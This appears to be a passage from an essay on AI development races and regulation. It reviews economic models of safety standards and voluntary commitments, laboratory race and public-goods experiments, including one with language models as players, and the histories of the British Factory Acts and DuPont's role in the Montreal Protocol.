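Many proposals require firms to do more for safety without limiting how fast they work. In Gan's model this helps, but less than it first appears, because safer research makes racing more attractive. When there is less danger, a month of delay can remove less of it, so a firm will go faster before it finds delay worthwhile.

In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if firms kept to their old speed. But they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across all the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. Requiring every firm to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the probability to 53.6%, even though firms raise their research share to 75%. Adding a common speed rule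 to this requirement lowers it to 4.1%. Gan therefore concludes that the White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026 and which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

The 75% figure shows a weakness in Gan's model, since a firm that spends 25% on safety and 75% on research has nothing left for its customers. Firms in the model can do this because only their worth at the end of the race counts, and income along the way has no value to them. Real companies need that income to pay for the next round of computing power, so they would probably offset less of a safety requirement. The offset should still exist, because it comes from the lower danger and not from spending nothing on customers.

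### A weak standard can make a product less safe

In Gan's model a safety requirement loses part of its effect. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) describes a case in which a requirement leaves a product less safe than no requirement would. One firm develops a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist firm, which is not a rival, adapts it for a particular use such as medicine or law. The developer moves first. Each firm can add performance and safety to the product, and they share the revenue.

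In the simplest version, each unit of performance or safety brings in revenue of 1, which the two firms split equally. Adding an amount x of either costs a firm x². An extra unit of safety earns each firm 0.5, so each adds safety until its marginal cost, 2x, reaches 0.5. Each firm therefore adds 0.25, giving the product 0.5 units of safety. The same calculation gives 0.5 units of performance.

Now suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 0.4 units of safety, which is less than the 0.5 it has without regulation. The developer can add no safety, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4 before selling it. The developer then earns 0.2, its half of the revenue from safety, at no cost. If it contributed as before, it would earn 0.25 less a cost of 0.0625, or 0.1875. So it stops contributing, and total safety drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

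| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Safety the specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Finished product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, finished product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

Without the law, the developer would not gain by adding no safety, because the specialist would add only its usual 0.25 and the developer's share of the revenue would be too small. The law guarantees that the specialist will fill the gap. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer's half of the resulting revenue is worth less to it than contributing as usual. Standards between 0.375 and 0.5 cause the damage. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to requiring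 restaurants to inspect every ingredient while giving their suppliers no duties, in which case the suppliers may check less.

The last row of the table shows the standard that gives the two firms their highest combined profit. Left alone, each firm spends too little on safety because it pays the full cost of its own safety work and gets half of the revenue. Promises to do more would not help, because the specialist moves last and would gain by adding only 0.25 whatever it had promised. A law that binds both firms removes that option, so each can invest knowing that the other must too. Safety doubles and each firm's profit rises by a sixth. If the law set the same standard of 1.0 for the finished product but put no duty on the developer, the product would still reach 1.0 units of safety, but the developer would contribute only enough to keep the specialist in business, and the specialist would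 make no profit.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard backfires, reducing safety, whenever costs are quadratic and the firms would have invested in both safety and performance without any rule. The effect also appeared in simulations where the firms bargained over how to split the revenue, but only for a narrow band of standards, and the reduction in safety was modest. A law that binds only the developer never backfires in the model. They present the result as a possibility, not a measurement of any existing law, and note that competition among general-purpose developers might prevent it, since specialists could choose a supplier that had already invested in safety. If a law binds only the companies at the end of the chain, a standard set at or below what companies already do may be the riskiest choice, although it is usually considered a cautious first step.

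### Penalties on risks worth taking

A law can also be too strict. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which skipping precautions is sometimes better for everyone. Two developers compete for a large prize. A careful developer pays for its precautions and advances at speed 1. A developer that skips them advances faster, say at speed 1.5, but may suffer a disaster that destroys its winnings. In a simulated population of 100 developers, each tends to copy those who earn more.

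If risk-takers finish races 1.5 times as fast as careful developers, developers as a group earn more by all taking risks than by all being careful, as long as the probability of disaster is below 1 − 1/1.5, or about 33%. Above about 78%, developers learn to be careful without any rule. They take risks that leave them all worse off only when the probability is between these two figures.

A penalty on every developer that skips precautions helps in the middle range of risk. When the risk is below 33%, it suppresses risk-taking that would have benefited the group, especially if the penalty is severe and easy to impose. A regulator could avoid this by exempting low-risk races, but early in the life of a technology it seldom knows which races are low-risk. For such cases, an earlier paper by the same group, *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*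 (2020), recommends rewarding careful developers, on the ground that rewards do less harm to innovation when the risk turns out to be low.

Under the 2021 proposal, two developers may agree before a race to take precautions, and the agreement holds only if both accept it. If a developer accepts and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that declines may take risks without penalty. When the probability of disaster is low, developers who decline take over the population. When it is in the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers accept the agreement, take precautions with others who accept, race against anyone who declines, and punish cheats. Declining brings no advantage against them, because they never stay careful while a rival races. When punishing a cheat sets the punisher back as much as it does the cheat, some developers accept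 the agreement and break it.

In Han and colleagues' model, developers choose whether to commit, but any developer that breaks its commitment must face a penalty. Unlike the single firm's pledge in Gan's model, the commitment binds nobody until the rival has accepted too. Han and colleagues tested this arrangement only with pairs of developers and left agreements among larger groups to later work.

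The model's weak point is its assumption that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, which is why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable. That assumption may fit a product that fails on launch. But if each disaster also cost outsiders ten times the value of the prize, taking the risk would be worthwhile only when the probability of disaster was below about 3%, and a developer that declined the agreement would be choosing for other people as well as for itself.

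### Where a limit should bite

If the danger comes from speed, Gan's results support limiting speed itself, for instance by capping the share of computing power that goes to capability research. Firms would still have a reason to cheat on such a cap. At the slow pace set by the common rule, a firm that secretly finishes one month early raises its expected payoff by about 2.7%, nearly all of it because the firm is more likely to win the prize. For a firm with a trillion dollars at stake, that is $27 billion for each month gained. If inspectors had a one-in-four chance of catching the firm, the fine would have to exceed $100 billion per month gained to deter it.

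A law could reduce the prize instead. When Gan cuts the prize from 3B to B and changes nothing else, racing firms put 8.4% of their computing power into research and the probability of catastrophe falls to 48.7%. This reduces the probability more than making every firm spend a quarter of its computing power on safety. Making a head start half as decisive has almost the same effect as cutting the prize. Gan does not assess specific policies of this kind, but a tax on exceptional profits or rules that help customers change suppliers would reduce the prize or the advantage of a head start, and officials could enforce them without seeing inside a research programme. These policies would also slow firms that pose no danger.

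When the danger comes from what a finished product does, the model of developer and specialist suggests that the law should cover the general-purpose developer, and that any standard should be stricter than what the firms would do anyway. A specialist cannot easily fix faults inherited from the developer, and a duty on the specialist alone lets the developer shift the cost to the specialist.

The models differ most on how to treat firms that refuse a limit. Han and colleagues would exempt them, so that a regulator who doesn't know which technologies are dangerous won't block harmless innovation. In Gan's scenario, a firm outside the limit keeps racing and can destroy the value of every firm inside it. Both can be right about different technologies, because an exemption does far more harm when one firm's failure ruins the others too. A law that applied only above some level of danger would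 combine the two approaches, if someone could measure the danger before the race ended.

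## Laboratory experiments with people playing races and setting rules

Race models require assumptions about how a firm reacts when a rival speeds up or when a rule covers only some of its competitors. Economists can test these assumptions by paying people to play simplified versions of the games in the models.

### A race for a prize of two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward 1 step. Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 tokens more that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last.

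The company in front at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Only winning and tied companies risked a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

A race lasts nine rounds on average. The table shows the expected earnings, in tokens, of players who never change their choice, and how often the participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

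| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Safe against an always Unsafe rival | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 90%, two careful players earn almost nine times as much as two who always choose Unsafe, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. One temptation is that a single Unsafe move beats a rival who stays Safe throughout. In a nine-round race, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 tokens to about 99. A rival who copies the move in the next round catches up, so playing Safe is the better choice only if each player expects the other to respond, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

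Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions: that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people with a stronger taste for gambles, measured in a separate task, would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% condition later, and people chose Unsafe somewhat more often there. But 69% of the participants in that condition were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition, and the difference in Unsafe choices is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality, age and sex.

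The paper's main findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers chose the analyses after seeing the data. They ran logistic regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In the fullest model, the coefficient for a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round was 0.607 (p = 0.002), enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 65%. The coefficient for each step of lead was −0.296 (p = 0.048), so players who were behind chose Unsafe more often.

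A p-value of 0.048 means that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong in about one sample in twenty. Researchers who can try several analyses have more chances of getting such a result, so exploratory p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. The finding about falling behind has this weakness, since it loses significance (p = 0.113) when the regression leaves out each player's first-round choice. It also applies only after rounds in which both players chose Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title.

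The finding about the rival's last move is more robust, since it is significant in all four regressions that include it. But it narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057) in a different type of model that the researchers had preregistered. It also does not establish causation, because the researchers did not control what rivals did, and the two players in each pair influenced each other throughout.

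If people copy a rival's speed, this fits models in which each firm goes slowly only as long as the other does. Their weak response to risk fits less well. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which players copy successful strategies. At its reference setting, the simulation predicts that players choose Unsafe about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three risk levels. Its predictions come close to the experimental results only when the simulated players respond far less to earnings. This is a reason to doubt that firms will slow down on their own once the danger is high enough.

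### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, replaced the human players with language models and had copies of the same model play each other. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

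GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe at the rate closest to people's, but it played differently. The rival's last move carried only 7% of the weight in predicting its choices, compared with 48% for people. Claude Sonnet 5 was close to people on this measure, at 51%, but chose Unsafe far less often. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Each model also kept to a narrow range of behaviour. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven common patterns, people showed all eleven and Claude Opus 5 only two.

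The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Describing the company's executive as very risk-seeking instead of very cautious raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for gambles had almost no relation to their Unsafe play. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They do not report this test for the seven models they compared with people, so it is unclear how well those models followed the race. Language models are therefore a poor substitute for human players in this game, and a worse one for company executives.

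### Moving to a group with sanctions

Other experiments let people choose whether to live under rules. In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published one with 84 participants in seven groups of twelve. In each of 30 rounds, participants joined either a community with sanctions or one without. Everyone then received 20 tokens and could put any number into their community's shared project. The experimenters multiplied each project's total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the community's members. In a community of twelve, a member got back only 0.13 tokens for each one contributed, so each member did better by keeping their tokens. Members of the community with sanctions could then spend a token to take three from another member, or to give another member one.

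In the first round, 37% of participants chose the community with sanctions, and in the last round 93% did. By then its members contributed an average of 19.3 of their 20 tokens, compared with 3.2 in the other community, and earned 51.4 tokens a round, compared with 41.9. In the early rounds, members of the community with sanctions had earned less than the others, partly because punishment took tokens from both the punisher and the punished.

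Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment exactly with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all three of their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford only 64% of participants chose the community with sanctions in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw that community did not earn significantly more than the one without. The averages still favoured sanctions in both cities, so this is the best-supported result among these experiments.

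This experiment is limited evidence about races because its two communities were separate. People who stayed out of the community with sanctions got no share of its project, whereas a company that stays outside a limit in an AI race can gain from its rivals' restraint.

### A rule that binds only some of the players

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players stay out of a binding agreement and still benefit from what its members contributed. The 164 participants, in Amsterdam, played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 points a round, and every point put into the common project returned 0.4 points to each group member, whoever contributed it. Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to be bound. Those who were willing then voted, and if they all agreed, each had to contribute all 20 points and they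 shared a cost of 2 points. The others could contribute whatever they liked. In another version, each point returned 0.65 points to each group member.

With a return of 0.4, three bound players each earn 23.3 points even if the fourth contributes nothing, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. The fourth player earns 44. Three is the smallest group that gains by restraining itself, the number Schelling calls *k*. Players who cared only about their own earnings would accept this arrangement, but most players did not.

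| Players willing to be bound | Approved when each point returns 0.4 | Approved when each point returns 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

Groups formed a binding body in 43% of rounds in the first version, and in 61% of the rounds in which anyone was willing in the second. Most of these bodies (83% and 68%) covered all four players. Having the option raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 points in the first version. The rise in the second version, from 12.4 to 14.1, was not statistically significant. When a group in the second version failed to agree, its members contributed 8.5 points on average, compared with 12.4 in groups that never had the option, but this difference could also be chance (p = 0.07).

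Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unfairness. Some may have been tactical, since the same four people met again in the next round and a refusal might have pushed the holdout to join. Either way, people accepted a common rule far more readily than a partial one that would also have been profitable. This fits the finding from race models that firms would welcome a rule binding all of them. It also suggests that fewer partial agreements will form than we would predict by counting who gains. In the earlier example of eleven firms, seven gain by restraining themselves while the other four race, but the seven might still refuse.

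Agreement also becomes harder in larger groups. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) compared groups of four, eight and twelve, adjusting the returns so that binding the same share of the group was equally profitable at each size. Groups of eight or twelve almost never formed a binding body. Most people were willing to go ahead when nearly everyone had joined, but a small minority objected, and one objector could block the vote. If each person has a 90% chance of agreeing, three people all agree 73% of the time and eleven only 31%. The larger groups also almost never had every member willing to join.

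These results apply mainly to voluntary pacts, where every signatory must consent. A legislature can bind a company that objects, and needs only a majority of its own members to do so.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can pace because both know the threshold above which development becomes dangerous. Climate economists, including Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in 2012, have run experiments to test what happens when people do not know where the threshold is. Each player can invest part of a personal fund in cutting imaginary emissions. If the group invests too little, it crosses the threshold and everyone suffers a large loss.

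According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), groups that know the threshold can usually avoid crossing it, but when the threshold is uncertain, cooperation collapses and disaster becomes almost certain.

Uncertainty about how much investment is needed to prevent a disaster can discourage players from investing. Suppose a disaster costs each of ten players 15 tokens, and the group avoids it by investing 100. If the other nine have put in 10 each, the last player gains by investing 10 tokens to prevent a loss of 15. Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be any value between 50 and 150. The last 10 tokens then cut the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 tokens to the player who gives them. Each player does better by giving nothing, although every 10 tokens invested within that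 range would reduce the group's expected loss by 15.

Groups that face an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups that face none. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before it becomes dangerous, so voluntary pacing is less likely than in models with a known threshold. A legal limit at a stated level would give firms a known threshold, with a penalty for crossing it, even if the level were partly a guess.

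### From a £2 prize to a company

The participants in these experiments had little in common with the people who run AI companies. Fernández Domingos and Han's participants were 28.5 years old on average, and the whole task took about 20 minutes. Kosfeld and colleagues' participants earned an average of €23.90 for a two-hour session. Companies decide over months, with lawyers and investors involved, and may have billions of dollars at stake. The percentages from these experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often companies would race or accept a rule.

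The experiments are better at testing a model's reasoning. If people who can see the payoffs do not behave as the theory predicts, the theory needs more than an assumption of self-interest. Companies might differ from the participants in either direction. A board that answers to shareholders would find it harder to turn down a profitable arrangement out of resentment, and would probably calculate risks more carefully. But the outsider in Kosfeld and colleagues' game took nothing from the players who bound themselves, whereas a company outside an AI limit could take its rivals' customers. Firms would therefore have a stronger reason to reject a partial rule than the players in Amsterdam had.

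In the race experiment, a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so it can't show whether people would slow down to protect the public. It also gave the players no rule to adopt, and the experiments with rules involved no race. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, liability or a coordinated slowdown to the race, which would test much more directly whether a binding limit changes how competitors behave.

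## Factory hours and ozone-damaging chemicals

Two historical cases show how producers responded to proposed laws that would bind them all. In the 1830s British textile manufacturers fought a limit on children's working hours, but thirty years later a group of pottery manufacturers asked Parliament for one. In the 1970s the American chemical company DuPont fought restrictions on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can gases that damage the ozone layer, but in 1986 it supported an international limit. The Factory Acts limited how mills used labour, and the ozone treaty limited chemicals already on sale. Neither stopped firms from developing anything, so the cases are better evidence about competitors under a common rule than about limits on research.

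### Hours in the mills

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx counts five labour laws that Parliament passed between 1802 and 1833 without voting any money to enforce them. According to the *Factories Act 1833*, mills had evaded the earlier laws, partly for lack of proper officers. The new Act applied to cotton, wool, flax, silk and similar mills that ran on steam or water power.

| Age | Limit under the 1833 Act |
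|---|---|
| Under 9 | No work, except in silk mills |
| 9 to 12 | 48 hours a week and 9 a day (10 a day in silk mills) |
| 13 to 17 | 69 hours a week and 12 a day, with no work between 8.30 p.m. and 5.30 a.m. |
| 18 and over | No limit |

The 48-hour limit applied to children under 11 after six months, but to 12-year-olds only after thirty months, in 1836. Four inspectors enforced the Act. Each could enter a mill whenever it was running, question people under oath, make binding rules, and personally convict offenders and fine them £1 to £20.

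Four inspectors had to cover about 4,000 mills, according to UK Parliament. An inspector who visited a different mill every working day would have needed more than three years to see his share of 1,000. The Act allowed only one fine a day for each kind of offence, so unless the government used its power to appoint assistants, a mill that overworked children all year could expect to pay about £6 a year in fines. In terms of the two-firm example, the probability of a fine was far too low to deter violations.

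The Act also let a mill run for fifteen hours a day and spread each child's permitted hours over them in any pattern. Owners moved children between shifts in such complicated ways that an inspector would have had to keep accounts for each child to prove a breach. Marx reports that in 1844 the inspectors told the Home Secretary they could not control the practice. By then, some owners who had obeyed the law were petitioning Parliament about unfair competition from those who had not, and they wanted stricter enforcement. They were in the worst position in the example, that of a careful firm whose rival has almost no chance of paying a fine.

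Parliament tightened the law in 1844 and extended the twelve-hour limit to women. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 then cut the day for women and for young people under 18 to eleven hours, and to ten from May 1848. Some owners went back to staggered shifts, and in 1850 a court ruled that the law permitted them. Parliament responded that year by restricting the work of women and young people to the same twelve-hour period, with an hour and a half for meals. This made their working day half an hour longer, but inspectors could now detect a breach from the time of day alone.

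### What opponents predicted

Andrew Ure, a writer who admired the factory system, called the 1833 limit a return to the dark ages. The economist Nassau Senior argued in 1837 that a cotton mill earned its whole net profit in the last hour of the day, so shortening the day by an hour would eliminate that profit. He treated the day's costs as fixed, but a mill that runs for fewer hours also uses less cotton.

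The Factory Acts did not bring the predicted ruin. Marx, a critic of the mill owners, calls cotton the model industry of England after the Act of 1850 and says that 1860 was its most prosperous year. He also cites a factory inspector's 1855 estimate that Prussian mill workers worked at least ten hours a week more than English ones. British mills therefore prospered under a limit that at least some foreign rivals did not face. But they also had a long lead in machinery, and nobody can say how much faster they would have grown without the Acts. Other countries followed, and Lord Shaftesbury, the leading campaigner for the Acts, told the House of Lords that twelve foreign countries had passed rules on children's work (Hansard, *HL Deb 24 July 1863*).

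Some opponents publicly changed their minds. *A History Of Factory Legislation*, by Hutchins and Harrison, describes the debates of 1860, when Parliament extended the limits to bleaching and dyeing works. Sir James Graham, a former Home Secretary, admitted he had been wrong to expect disaster and said the Factory Act had worked "without materially injuring the masters". His statement is an impression, not a measurement, but it is more credible because he had predicted the opposite.

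### Whose law was the 1833 Act?

Some mill owners may have supported the Act. Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, proposed that the largest manufacturers wanted it. A post on the history blog Jane Takes On History, *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020), quotes his view that the Act's purpose was to "increase the cost of production of many of the smaller textile mills". Large mills mostly ran on steam and depended less on children than the smaller mills on rivers, which also wanted to run longer hours to make up time lost to drought and flood. On this account, the Act was an early case of raising rivals' costs, like the paperwork rule that only firm A can afford.

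The Act's wording only partly fits this theory. It let a mill that had lost time because of too little or too much water run three extra hours a week until it caught up, as long as it did so within six months. At that rate, a water mill that lost a full 69-hour week would have needed 23 weeks to recover it. Legislators who wanted only to hurt water mills would be unlikely to have included this clause, but the allowance was so small that the Act probably still hurt water mills more than steam mills.

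The same pattern has a simpler explanation. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, describes the small mills and the water mills as the worst "in every respect", so a law that Parliament passed purely for the children's sake would also have hit them hardest. The book says these mills were already dying out, so the law may not have caused their later decline. Mill owners generally campaigned so hard against the Act that in 1835 the government proposed to stop protecting 12-year-olds, but the Commons refused. Marvel's theory holds only if the big steam-mill owners stayed out of that campaign.

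Other writers credit different groups. Some economists point to the adult mill workers, who had their own reasons to want shorter hours. The economic historian Karl Polanyi pointed to landowners, who were quarrelling with the manufacturers over food prices, and Marx says the landowners' party backed the 1844 Act because of that quarrel. Marvel's account is stronger on who bore the cost than on who wrote the law, since large mills could gain from a rule that others had fought for.

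### Manufacturers who asked for a limit

By the 1850s some employers were saying openly that they could not shorten hours alone. A master bleacher told a parliamentary committee in 1857 that long hours were unnecessary and that he worked late only because others did. He said the more respectable masters would agree to shorter hours, but the smaller ones worked night and day. The committee decided against a law and "earnestly" recommended that bleachers cut their hours voluntarily, but Parliament passed a law three years later.

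The best-known request came from the Staffordshire potteries. Marx quotes a petition to the government in which 26 firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, deplored the effects of child labour and asked for "some legislative enactment". He presents it as proof that competition made voluntary limits impossible.

The quotation is genuine. Hutchins and Harrison found the memorial on the page that Marx cites, in the first report of the Children's Employment Commission (1863). They add that it is undated and seems to be from 1862, whereas Marx dates it to the start of 1863. H. A. Bruce, the minister who introduced the resulting bill, summarised the memorial to the Commons in June 1864, according to Hansard's *bill 55 second reading*.

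But Marx's quotation leaves out the reason the potters gave next, which was that no agreement among manufacturers could work because "a portion only of the employers" would consent to it. The potters don't mention competition, Marx's explanation, in any of the passages that these sources reproduce. Competition may well be why some employers refused, but others perhaps saw nothing wrong with employing eight-year-olds. Either way, the potters faced the same obstacle as Detemple and Kosfeld's larger groups.

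The 26 firms were also a minority. North Staffordshire had 180 pottery factories at the time, according to the local history page *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*, so about one firm in seven signed. The signers did not get the law they wanted. According to Viscount Ingestre, a local member of Parliament, the memorial asked for a ban on work before the age of ten, but Bruce's bill let children start at eight if they worked half days and went to school. Several speakers told the Commons that the manufacturers disliked this system.

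The trade nevertheless came to support the Act of 1864. Hutchins and Harrison quote an 1867 letter in which a manufacturer estimated that nineteen-twentieths of earthenware makers, himself included, had opposed the Act at first, and that the same proportion would now be unwilling to lose it. One man's estimate is weak evidence about a whole industry, but it is consistent with the memorial, since a firm could want a legal limit and still oppose this one.

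An 1871 pact in Blackburn shows why voluntary agreements are a poor substitute for legal limits. Marx reports that when cotton became expensive, the town's manufacturers agreed to shorten working time for a fixed period. The richer firms, which both spun and wove, took advantage of the lower output to expand at the expense of the smaller ones. The small employers then urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money to do it.

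### DuPont and the ozone layer

The second case concerns CFCs, which do not burn and are barely toxic. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronic parts. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy a great many molecules of the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light.

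DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also asked the government to wait two or three years, warning that industries tied to CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. Consumers acted before the government did. The household products company Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its spray cans in 1975, others followed, and federal agencies then moved to end most such uses. European governments refused to do the same. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the aerosol ban cost American producers about 20% of the world market, which makes it an unusually clear example of what an industry can lose when its country restricts a product alone. The ban also left American factories with spare capacity, and for more than a decade CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation.

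DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner (2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). It stopped in the early 1980s, when the National Academy of Sciences reduced its forecast of ozone loss to between 2% and 4% and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman later in the decade, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Any company that switched first would have had to sell a more expensive chemical than its rivals.

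In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency were calling for an immediate 85% cut, and Steed thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it supported an international limit.

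The limit also made commercial sense. DuPont expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times the price of the two most common CFCs, and few companies had the skill and capital to make them. Users could bear the increase because CFCs were a small part of their products' cost. If the refrigerant makes up 1% of the cost of a refrigerator, a tenfold price rise adds only 9%. But without a law, users would have stayed with the cheaper CFCs.

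### Profit, power or science

Writers who agree on these events disagree about why DuPont changed its position. Maxwell and Briscoe stress its economic interest, though they conclude that the treaty also needed public alarm and scientific evidence. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that the growing consensus among scientists drove the change. Falkner thinks this account leaves out what he calls "technological power". Governments never seriously considered developing substitutes themselves, so the timetable depended largely on what companies said was feasible and how soon.

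Profit alone does not explain when DuPont changed its position. CFCs had been a poor business since the late 1970s, yet DuPont went on defending them for years. In 1985 and 1986, the scientific evidence grew stronger and a law became more likely. A law only in the United States would have repeated the experience of the aerosol ban, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances that it would give European producers no advantage.

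The scientific explanation fits the events of March 1988 best. NASA's Ozone Trends Panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs entirely. A DuPont official testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Falkner replies that the report was not conclusive and recommended no policy, and that most of the industries that used CFCs read the same evidence and kept defending the weaker limit. So the evidence did not persuade companies with nothing to gain. Most plausibly, science changed what governments were likely to do, which made a limit on everyone DuPont's best available option.

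The option was also affordable. CFCs accounted for 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and about 0.5% of revenue at Hoechst, the largest German producer, in the late 1980s. Companies that earned most of their income from CFCs might have interpreted the evidence differently.

DuPont also gained less than it had hoped. Makers of spray cans in Europe switched to cheaper hydrocarbons, and electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or to skip cleaning them. Even if the regulation was in DuPont's interest, the company did not control it for long. Congress taxed the extra profits on CFCs and set limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), substitutes that DuPont had invested in but that still do some damage to ozone.

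### Quotas, dates and the trade ban

The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, and its revisions set these limits for industrial countries:

| Agreement | Limit on CFCs |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | No more than the 1986 level from mid-1989, 20% less from mid-1993, 50% less from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Complete end by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Complete end by 1996 |

Developing countries had ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid for by richer countries helped them switch to substitutes. HCFCs stayed legal for longer. The Copenhagen revision allowed some use until 2030, and in 1995 the parties moved the main phase-out date to 2020, with ten more years for servicing existing equipment.

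The Protocol dealt with outsiders in two ways. It took effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it, so no small group had to restrain itself alone. This threshold corresponds to Schelling's *k*, the smallest profitable group. Members also agreed to ban imports of CFCs from non-members beginning in 1990, and later imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A company that moved its CFC plant to a non-member would have lost its customers in every member country.

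The Protocol calculated each country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members, so those exports counted against its own quota. Staying outside therefore meant losing both suppliers and markets, and eventually every country joined. The trade ban was not the only reason, because the fund and the extra ten years also encouraged developing countries to sign.

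As with factory hours, some of the most forceful predictions were wrong. The electronics industry had called its main cleaning solvent, CFC-113, essential, and the American military required its use. According to Falkner, world consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigeration was slower to change. Its use of ozone-damaging chemicals rose until 1990, and American car makers then complained that 140 million cars on the road still needed CFCs for their air conditioning. The US government, which had been urging a faster end to CFC production, had to ask DuPont to continue it for an extra year.

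### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide was harder to phase out. Farmers inject this ozone-destroying gas into the soil to kill pests, weeds and fungi before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. The parties brought it under the Protocol in 1992. Producers and growers resisted, and Falkner writes that it was still a "thorny issue" at the 1995 meeting in Vienna, where industrial countries accepted an end date of 2010. In 1997 the parties moved that date to 2005 and gave developing countries until 2015.

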